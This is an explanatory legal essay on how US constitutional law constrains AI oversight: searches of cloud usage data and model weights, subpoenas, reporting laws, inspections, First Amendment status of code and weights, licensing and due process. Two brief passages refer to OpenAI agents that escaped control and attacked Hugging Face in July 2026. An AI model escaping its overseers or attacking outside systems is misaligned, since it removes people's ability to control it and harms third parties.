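The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had made Google identify phones near a credit union at the time of the crime. Six justices agreed that this was a search, although it covered only two hours of each suspect's movements. The majority did not apply the third-party doctrine, because the data was very revealing and users had not "shared" it with Google in the ordinary sense. It compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

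It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. The defence lawyers' association NACDL thinks it also applies to other kinds of data, depending on how sensitive the data is and whether the user really meant to share it. The lawyer William Fallon points to a 2025 ruling in which Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. That ruling came before *Chatrie*, and other courts may now be less willing to follow it.

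### Identity, chip-hours and logs

Lu distinguishes usage data from encrypted content. She expects the Fourth Amendment not to protect usage data, including how much computing a customer bought and the provider's usage logs, because providers use these records in their ordinary business. Several appeals courts have ruled that it does not protect internet addresses either.

Lu wrote before *Chatrie*, but her conclusion about usage data probably still holds. A customer who rents chips by the hour knows that the provider counts the hours. The bill may reveal when a developer is training its next model, which is a valuable secret, but little about anyone's private life. Judges also allow companies less privacy than they allow individuals.

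Execution logs are harder to classify. The provider's record of which customer had which machines is usage data. The fuller log a developer keeps in its own software looks more like a private document. Readings from the chips probably count as usage data if the provider can already see them. It may not matter that the provider records them only because the law requires it, since the telephone company in *Smith* also made its record for the police.

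If inspectors clamped their own meter around a power cable inside a developer's building, that physical intrusion would be a search. Measuring from outside can also be a search. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that police searched a home when they pointed a thermal camera at it from the street. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city in Illinois searched homes when it recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable because the city was not looking for crimes. A data centre's owner would have a weaker claim than the residents in those cases.

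### Code, training data and weights

The leading case on stored content is *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they needed one. The provider's terms let it look at customers' emails, but the court reasoned that customers still kept some privacy, just as hotel guests do even though staff can enter their rooms.

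Lu applies this reasoning to training data and other files in the cloud. She compares encryption to a lock on a briefcase, because a customer who encrypts files or uses confidential computing has taken a deliberate step to keep others out. In 2001, the legal scholar Orin Kerr had argued instead that encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never stopped officials from translating something they lawfully hold. Lu answers that anyone can learn a language, but hardly anyone can guess an encryption key.

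After *Chatrie*, a developer may not need to win that argument. If documents on Google's servers still belong to the user in the relevant sense, a developer's source code should too, whether or not it is encrypted. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result as the majority by asking whether the data was the user's property. He noted that Google's terms called it "your" information and that users could edit it, delete it and keep others out. The big cloud providers' terms also leave customers in control of their data, so a developer's weights would probably count as its property under his test, but the provider's billing records would not.

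The government could argue that *Chatrie* protects people doing ordinary things on their phones, not a company renting ten thousand chips. Some judges might accept that, but it would be odd to protect an engineer's emails about a training program and not the program itself.

| Item | Is taking it from a cloud provider a search of the customer's data? | What officials would probably need |
|---|---|---|
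| Customer identity | Probably not | A subpoena or a reporting law |
| Chip-hours | Probably not | A subpoena or a reporting law |
| Execution logs | Probably not for the provider's log, probably yes for the customer's | A court order for the first, a warrant for the second |
| Source code | Very likely | A warrant |
| Training data | Very likely, even if much of it came from public websites | A warrant |
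| Weights | Very likely | A warrant |

### Asking the developer instead

Officials can often avoid needing a warrant by subpoenaing the developer. Since the 1940s, the Supreme Court has let agencies subpoena a company's own documents without probable cause if the agency has legal authority, the demand is specific enough and the documents are reasonably relevant. A corporation can't refuse on the ground that its files would incriminate it. If Congress authorized it, an agency could probably subpoena OpenAI's training code without suspecting the company of wrongdoing.

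Officials need less evidence to get code from its owner than from the owner's cloud provider. One reason is that a developer that receives a subpoena can ask a judge to cancel it before handing anything over, whereas a cloud customer may never hear of a demand sent to its provider.

*Carpenter* sharpened this difference by holding that a subpoena to the phone company was not enough to obtain location records. Orin Kerr's *Does Carpenter Revolutionize the Law of Subpoenas?* (2018) quotes the lawyer Marty Lederman, who thought this part of the ruling might bring "a fundamental transformation of national subpoena practices". Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, argued in *Chatrie* that orders to produce documents were originally not searches at all.

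### When a provider searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment applies when a company searches its customers' files as the government's agent, but not when it does so for its own reasons. Most of the relevant cases involve images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to search for them.

In 2020 the Sixth Circuit decided another case, also called *United States v. Miller*. Google had compared a customer's files with the hashes of known abuse images and reported the matches. The court held that Google was not an agent of the state, because no law had compelled it to scan. Companies have had little trouble showing a motive of their own. In a case that Lu describes, Facebook only had to state that it had "an independent business purpose" for monitoring its service.

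In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one picture attached to an email, and AOL forwarded the whole email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which handles reports of child sexual abuse material. The centre's staff opened the email and all four attachments. Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that the centre was acting as part of the government or as its agent, and that it had searched more than AOL had. Appeals courts still disagree about whether police may open a file without a warrant when only a computer has checked it. The court in *Miller* (2020) allowed it because hash matching is so reliable.

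Lu thinks the cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have been lawful under these cases, because it required providers to report training runs they knew about but not to search for them. If a law made Amazon read customers' code for signs of a dangerous model, Amazon would need a warrant, as the police would. It does not appear to do this now, so it could hardly claim to be acting for its own reasons.

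A law requiring providers to run a classifier on chip readings would fall somewhere in between. The provider would be examining its own hardware, so the monitoring itself may not be a search of the customer's property. But an alarm would not justify opening the customer's files. A file that matches a hash is almost certainly the known image, whereas at the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, only one alarm in hundreds might be real at a large provider. An official who opened the files would also learn far more than the provider had known.

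Providers could also ask customers to agree to searches. Courts are divided on whether accepting terms of service counts as consent. A federal court in California held in 2020 that a Microsoft user had consented to a scan of his online folders by accepting terms that allowed it. Other courts, like the one in *Warshak*, want much more explicit terms, and Lu finds none in the agreements of the three largest cloud providers. If Congress ordered providers to add them, customers could argue that their consent was not voluntary.

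### Reporting laws

The best precedent for requiring regular reports on computing is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act by six votes to three. The Court held that making banks keep records was not a search, because officials still needed legal process to see them. It also upheld the requirement that banks report large cash transactions, because the banks had taken part in the transactions and companies have no unlimited right to keep their business secret.

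A duty to report customers who use more than a certain amount of computing fits this precedent well. The provider is a party to the rental, and the law specifies in advance what the provider must report instead of leaving that to an official. But Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, two of the six justices in the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, and the government would not have had a majority without them.

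A provider can object to a demand for its own records even if its customers cannot. In 2019 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb hand over data on its hosts every month. The judge thought the law was probably an unreasonable search of Airbnb's records, partly because it covered so many people who weren't suspected of anything. This is another reason to set a high threshold. A report on a cloud provider's fifty largest customers resembles the bank reports, but a report on every customer is closer to the New York law.

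### Inspections without a warrant

Inspectors usually need a warrant to enter business premises without consent, but there is an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a junkyard that dismantled cars, looking for stolen parts. The Supreme Court allowed such inspections without a warrant if:

- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business
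- the inspections are necessary for the regulation to work
- the law tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

The Court narrowed the exception in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court voted five to four to strike down the duty to show the register, but did not object to the duty to keep it. Before officials punish a business for refusing a demand, they must normally give it the chance to have a neutral decision-maker review that demand.

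*Patel* matters for bills that let officials demand code "on request", such as Senator Josh Hawley's evaluation bill. If a developer could not have a judge review the demand before the daily fines began, the bill would have much the same defect as the hotel ordinance. Congress could fix this by having officials use subpoenas, and could require the developer to preserve the files while the judge decided.

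The majority in *Patel* counted only four industries that the Court had treated as closely regulated: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. AI computing would not qualify today, because almost no federal rules apply to training in the United States. But an industry does not need a long history of regulation to qualify. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify.

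If Congress passed a detailed licensing law for the largest training runs, the government could make a reasonable case that the sites where they take place had become closely regulated. It would have to show that the work poses a clear danger to the public, which the majority in *Patel* did not find in hotels. The argument would be much weaker for an ordinary data centre that hosts websites and payroll software. A court would also expect a law like the Sanders and Casar bill to say when inspectors may come and what they may examine.

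If the exception did not apply, officials could still carry out routine inspections with an administrative warrant. A judge can issue one based on a neutral plan, such as visiting every large site once a year, without any sign that a particular company has broken the law.

### Powers that officials already have

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers services that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", which probably includes renting out AI chips. It sets different requirements for different data:

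- With a subpoena, investigators can get a customer's name, address, payment details, session times and the types of service used.
- For other usage records, they need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation.
- For content, they generally need a warrant. The statute allows a subpoena for some older files, but the large providers have insisted on warrants since *Warshak*.

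Investigators can also tell a provider to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, and can renew the request once. Under a 2018 amendment, an American provider must hand over data it controls even if it stores the data abroad. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, the provider may give officials the data without waiting for a court. This emergency exception could have helped officials in July 2026 if OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked a hospital.

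These tools are for investigating crimes, and training a large model is not a crime, so the Act does not let officials use them just to find out who is training one. The Act also forbids providers from volunteering customers' usage records to the government, with a few exceptions such as emergencies and customer consent. A voluntary version of the monitoring scheme that Egan and Heim propose would therefore need a change in the law or a consent clause in each customer's contract.

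Intelligence agencies have had broader powers under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that the section lets the government collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants, and compels American companies to help. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

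In April 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help with surveillance, after a secret court had ruled that one company did not have to help. The New York Times reported that the company ran a data centre. The new definition covers any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. That includes data centres that only house other companies' machines. The Justice Department promised to use the change only for the type of company in the court case, but the statute does not include that limit.

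Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, and that the surveillance court can still punish a company that disobeys them. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives their end date as 17 March 2027. Supporters hope to renew the section through the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November it was still undecided whether the bill would include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net. One Senate bill would narrow the definition of a provider again and require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans.

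Under the existing orders, the agencies could in principle target an engineer in Shanghai who rents chips in Texas, and perhaps obtain files the engineer stored there. They are not allowed to target OpenAI or anyone else in the United States. If the engineer alone had the key to those files, whether officials could make the provider write software to bypass the encryption would depend partly on free speech law.

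### Code and weights as trade secrets

A developer required to give its code to the government can also object under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides approved, and the agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

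The result depended on what confidentiality the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or disclosing that data in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the statute specified how the agency could use companies' data, and a company that still applied for approval accepted those terms in exchange for the right to sell its product. Where Monsanto had a claim, it was entitled to compensation but could not stop the programme.

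A law requiring developers to show their weights to federal testers under strict secrecy would probably not be a taking, because a trade secret keeps its value as long as competitors do not learn it. Developers would have a strong takings claim if officials promised secrecy and then published the weights or gave them to a rival.

Congress could try to avoid paying developers for disclosing their code by warning them in advance that it might do so. It could then argue that developers accept this condition in exchange for permission to release a model, as Monsanto did to sell its pesticides. That argument has become weaker. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that being allowed to sell an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. The government would therefore have to persuade judges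 that permission to release a powerful AI model is a special benefit, like permission to sell a pesticide. In 2002, a federal appeals court had already struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes.

Developers worry more about theft than publication, and takings law offers them little protection against theft. If foreign hackers stole a model's weights from a federal computer, the developer would lose its secret, but courts do not usually treat a crime by outsiders as a taking by the government. The developer would probably be compensated only if Congress had provided for compensation in the law requiring developers to hand over their weights.

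## Whether a rule on running code restrains speech

A developer that had to get approval before running its training code could also object under the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge "the freedom of speech". Training code is text that people write and other people read. If running it counted as speech, an approval rule would be censorship in advance, which American courts allow only in narrow circumstances. Judges have protected code fairly well when people want to publish it, but much less when the government restricts what the code does on a computer.

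### When code counts as speech

In the 1990s, exporting encryption software from the United States required a licence, and posting the code online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit sided with him by two votes to one. The majority treated source code as expression because cryptographers use it to state ideas exactly and to check each other's work. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a new ruling, so the opinion is influential but not binding.

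The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor's challenge to the same rules. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects all source code. But it also told judges to consider what the code does and to apply intermediate scrutiny, which allows a rule if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the export rules met that test.

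*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can inform each other even through object code, the translated version that a computer runs. It still upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, which was not speech. The same court had already held that a person who uses code to instruct a machine is not speaking in the constitutional sense.

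The most important recent ruling concerns files for 3D-printing guns, which New Jersey forbids anyone to distribute to people in the state who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause 2026), the Third Circuit held in February that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Krause, writing for the court, noted that robbing a bank may be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to do it. Judges must consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained enough about its files.

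Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness to be covered. It argues that the appeals courts now disagree on this. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026), and the justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case.

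### Publishing code, running it and releasing weights

These cases support quite different answers for the three things an AI rule might restrict.

| What the rule restricts | Strength of the free-speech claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing training code | Strong | Researchers read it and learn from it |
| Running training code | Weak | The developer is instructing a machine |
| Releasing weights | Uncertain | People mostly use weights to run a model, but some study them |

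A researcher who posts a training program to show colleagues a new method is in much the same position as Bernstein. A company that runs the program on 50,000 rented chips is only giving instructions to the chips. The run is not speech, even if the company published the same program the day before.

Weights are harder to classify. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights, because engineers discuss algorithms with each other but don't discuss the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*. Krause points out that the court expressed no opinion on object code, and the Second Circuit was willing to protect it when one programmer sends it to another. Researchers who publish weights so that others can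 examine how a model works could rely on the Second Circuit's position. A company that publishes weights for customers to run has a weaker claim, because courts have treated aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass, as products rather than speech.

### Chatbot answers as speech

A developer could argue instead that the finished model will produce speech, so a rule against training it restricts that speech before it exists. The argument depends first on whether a chatbot's answers count as speech, which no appeals court appears to have decided.

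In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit proceed, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025) reports that she rejected the company's argument "at least for now". The parties then agreed to settle, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

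Free-speech groups think she was wrong. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that if AI output has no protection, the government will have almost unlimited power over what AI systems may tell people. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case on the reader's right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. That argument has good precedent in a 1965 case, in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign communist propaganda by post, although the foreigners who wrote it could hardly claim constitutional rights. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, but not to treat the model itself as a speaker.

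If a model's answers are speech, a developer could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. The tax exempted small users, so it fell on a handful of large papers, much as a compute threshold singles out a few large companies. The government could cite a 1986 case in which the Court let New York officials close a bookshop because prostitutes were working there. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the books were not the reason for it.

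A permit rule aimed at hacking and biological weapons is more like the closed bookshop, since the rule applies because of what the model could do. A regulator that refused a permit because a model might criticise the government would be acting as a censor. An order to stop a chatbot that millions of people already use affects listeners more directly than a training permit does, so it is more likely to raise a serious free-speech question.

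### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb

A prior restraint forbids a communication before it takes place, instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. The Supreme Court has presumed such measures unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which officials had shut down a scandal sheet. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices whose votes the newspapers needed sided with them because they could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

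The nearest case on dangerous technical knowledge is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, using information its writer had pieced together without access to classified documents. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. He reasoned that wrongly blocking it would infringe the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it could help bring about a nuclear war.

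The argument for AI permits is very similar because it also depends on irreversible harm. But the government abandoned the case later that year after another newspaper published much of the same information, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The judge also knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. They find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. The OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence of danger, but it was not comparable to a nuclear explosion.

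The *Progressive* case matters most for proposals to keep AI research secret. Mark and Scher call enforcing such secrecy a "classic prior restraint" and think it could survive a legal challenge only with hard evidence about the particular research. MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban some research altogether, would face at least as much difficulty in an American court. A rule that left researchers free to publish and restricted only large training runs would mostly avoid this problem.

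### What a licensing scheme needs

Courts do allow some licensing of speech. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without asking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure lacked three safeguards:

1. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
2. A court must rule promptly, and any ban before then must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.
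3. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it is harmless.

Officials also need clear standards, so that they cannot refuse people they dislike and then invent a reason. In 1971 the Court set limits for what counts as quick, giving customs officers 14 days to go to court over a picture seized as obscene and the lower court 60 days to decide.

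The requirements are looser when officials do not judge what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a rule requiring permits for gatherings of more than fifty people in city parks. It did not demand the *Freedman* safeguards, because the rule applied whatever the gathering was about. The city still needed adequate standards for deciding applications and had to let applicants challenge denials in court.

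### Approval before training code runs

A rule requiring approval before large training runs would probably not need the *Freedman* safeguards, because running code is mostly not speech. But the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that AI has strong First Amendment protection. Including the safeguards would be a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole law.

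| Feature | Would help save the rule | Would help sink it |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Running a job above a compute threshold | Publishing or discussing code |
| Grounds for refusal | Published tests for specific dangers | A general judgement that the work is unsafe or undesirable |
| Time | A fixed deadline | No deadline, or a pause until an agency is ready |
| Court review | A ruling within weeks | Review only after a long internal appeal |
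| Burden of proof | The official must justify a refusal | The developer must prove safety |

The last row is a problem for supporters of permits, who mainly want the developer to prove that its work is safe. Under *Freedman*, the official would have to prove the danger, perhaps before the model exists. The government's best answer is that it is licensing a hazardous activity, not judging a message. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sex shops, three justices dropped the third safeguard for roughly that reason but kept the requirements of a quick decision and prompt court review.

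If a court treated training as speech, it would have to strike down a requirement for "broad scientific consensus" and public support, such as Hinton, Bengio and others have proposed for superintelligence, because the government cannot make a developer wait for public approval of its speech. Automatically approving any job within set limits would be much easier to defend than approving each version of the code, since officials would rarely need to read what the developer had written.

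Safety tests create another difficulty, because a tester who fails a model for giving instructions to make a pathogen is judging the content of its text. A court might then apply strict scrutiny, which the test in Montana's Right to Compute Act resembles. Mark and Scher think a rule against helping with biological weapons could pass strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent.

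Mark and Scher concede that safety training can unintentionally change a model, including its political slant, so a required test might also affect lawful speech. They compare a ban on weapons instructions with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, which is plainly censorship. Most cases are easier to classify than intermediate ones, such as a test for "manipulative" political arguments, which Congress would be wise to leave out of any required testing.

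The government could defend the rule much more easily if a court treated it as neutral about content. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market affected speech, but upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. The justices gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security, and would probably do the same for AI.

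Informal approval has fewer safeguards than any of the bills. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accuses the Trump administration of running a "de facto AI model licensing system" under a framework the administration has refused to publish. If that description is right and a court found that the licensing decisions restrained speech, the court would probably strike the system down for its lack of public standards alone.

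### Reports that state facts and reports that give opinions

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, though courts apply that limit fairly loosely in commerce. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

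A report that a customer used ten million chip-hours in March fits that description. Lu expects courts to uphold requirements to file such reports, because cloud providers already have the figures and nobody disputes what they mean. She is much more doubtful about making a provider say whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The provider would have to guess at the model's abilities and decide what counts as malicious, so its report would be partly opinion.

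Recent rulings support her distinction. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a California law that required online services to report on their products' risks to children. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement because it made companies give opinions on what was harmful. The court has also rejected compulsory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagree about whether it causes cancer. Scientists also disagree about the dangers of AI models, so a law that made every large developer describe its model as a catastrophic risk would be hard to defend in court.

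The first important test for AI is xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, criticizing the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he applied the *Central Hudson* test, which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary, instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test. He also warned that xAI might still win once the facts were clearer. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. In its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief, the Knight Institute supports transparency laws on the ground that AI companies control most of the information about their own systems.

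A confidential report to the government differs from a public notice, and it is not obvious that either commercial-speech test applies to it. Applying strict scrutiny would go too far, because it would call tax returns and many other official forms into question. Developers could still argue for it on the ground that a report no customer sees is not commercial speech. In 2011 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a fund manager's free-speech objection to giving the financial regulator a confidential list of its holdings, and reports of chip-hours look very similar to that list.

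Congress could require developers to submit their existing test results, including the questions and scores, and leave officials to interpret them. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise asking for facts rather than judgements in public disclosures.

### Orders to write decryption tools

Usage reports do not require a provider to break its customers' encryption, but an order to hand over code or training data might. In 2016 a federal judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. Apple argued, among other things, that the order forced it to speak. The FBI then unlocked the phone another way, and the courts never settled whether the order compelled speech.

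Lu thinks such an order would probably be compelled speech, because it would make engineers write code that contradicted the company's promises to its customers. Bernabei and colleagues expect similar resistance if the government requires monitoring software on AI chips.

Lu's argument looks weaker since the Third Circuit's ruling. A decryption tool's only purpose would be to make a machine do something, not to tell readers what the company thinks, which is close to Krause's description of code that the First Amendment does not cover. A provider could answer that its engineers still have to write the source code, and that signing the finished program tells the machine, and perhaps the public, that the company approves of it. Some judges might accept that. But the stronger objections are probably practical and statutory. A tool that opens one customer's data may open everyone's, and officials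 would need a law that clearly allowed the order.

### When a developer gains a right to its licence

Even if training is not speech, the government cannot take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. For a licence, the first question is whether the developer has a property interest in it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university declined to rehire a lecturer after his one-year contract, without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing. He hoped to stay, but neither his contract nor state law entitled him to.

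Mark and Scher apply this to AI models. They think a developer is unlikely to have a protected interest in a model that does not exist yet, but might claim one because of money already spent on preparation. They therefore want the law to state exactly when an entitlement begins, and favour licences that expire unless renewed.

Suppose a regulator licenses a run up to 10^25 FLOP and requires tests before the developer continues. If the licence clearly ends there, the developer has little claim to the next stage, even after spending $17 million on computing. But if the regulator cancels the licence halfway, the developer loses something the law gave it. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault.

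How much of a hearing the developer gets depends on three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): how important the private interest is, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much a better procedure would burden the government. In an emergency, the hearing can come after the government acts. In 1908 the Court allowed Chicago to seize rotten food without hearing the owner first, and Mark and Scher expect it to allow the same for a model that poses an imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow this pattern.

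A shutdown order for an existing model differs from a refused permit because the developer owns the weights, and perhaps the machines, whether or not it has a licence. The developer would therefore not need *Roth* to show that it had a property interest at stake.

Due process also requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to know what they forbid. In Krause, the court upheld New Jersey's ban on files that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun, because whether a file can do that is a question of fact. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because there is no comparable way to check whether it applies.

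Mark and Scher conclude that the Constitution allows effective AI regulation if Congress drafts it carefully. Their paper also appears under Mark's name alone as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). MIRI, which supervised the project, calls the paper a starting point and says the subject lies outside its technical team's expertise. The main conclusion still looks sound for a rule requiring a permit to run very large jobs, but it is less secure for a ban on releasing weights. Mark and Scher accept that secrecy rules for research would face a much harder test.
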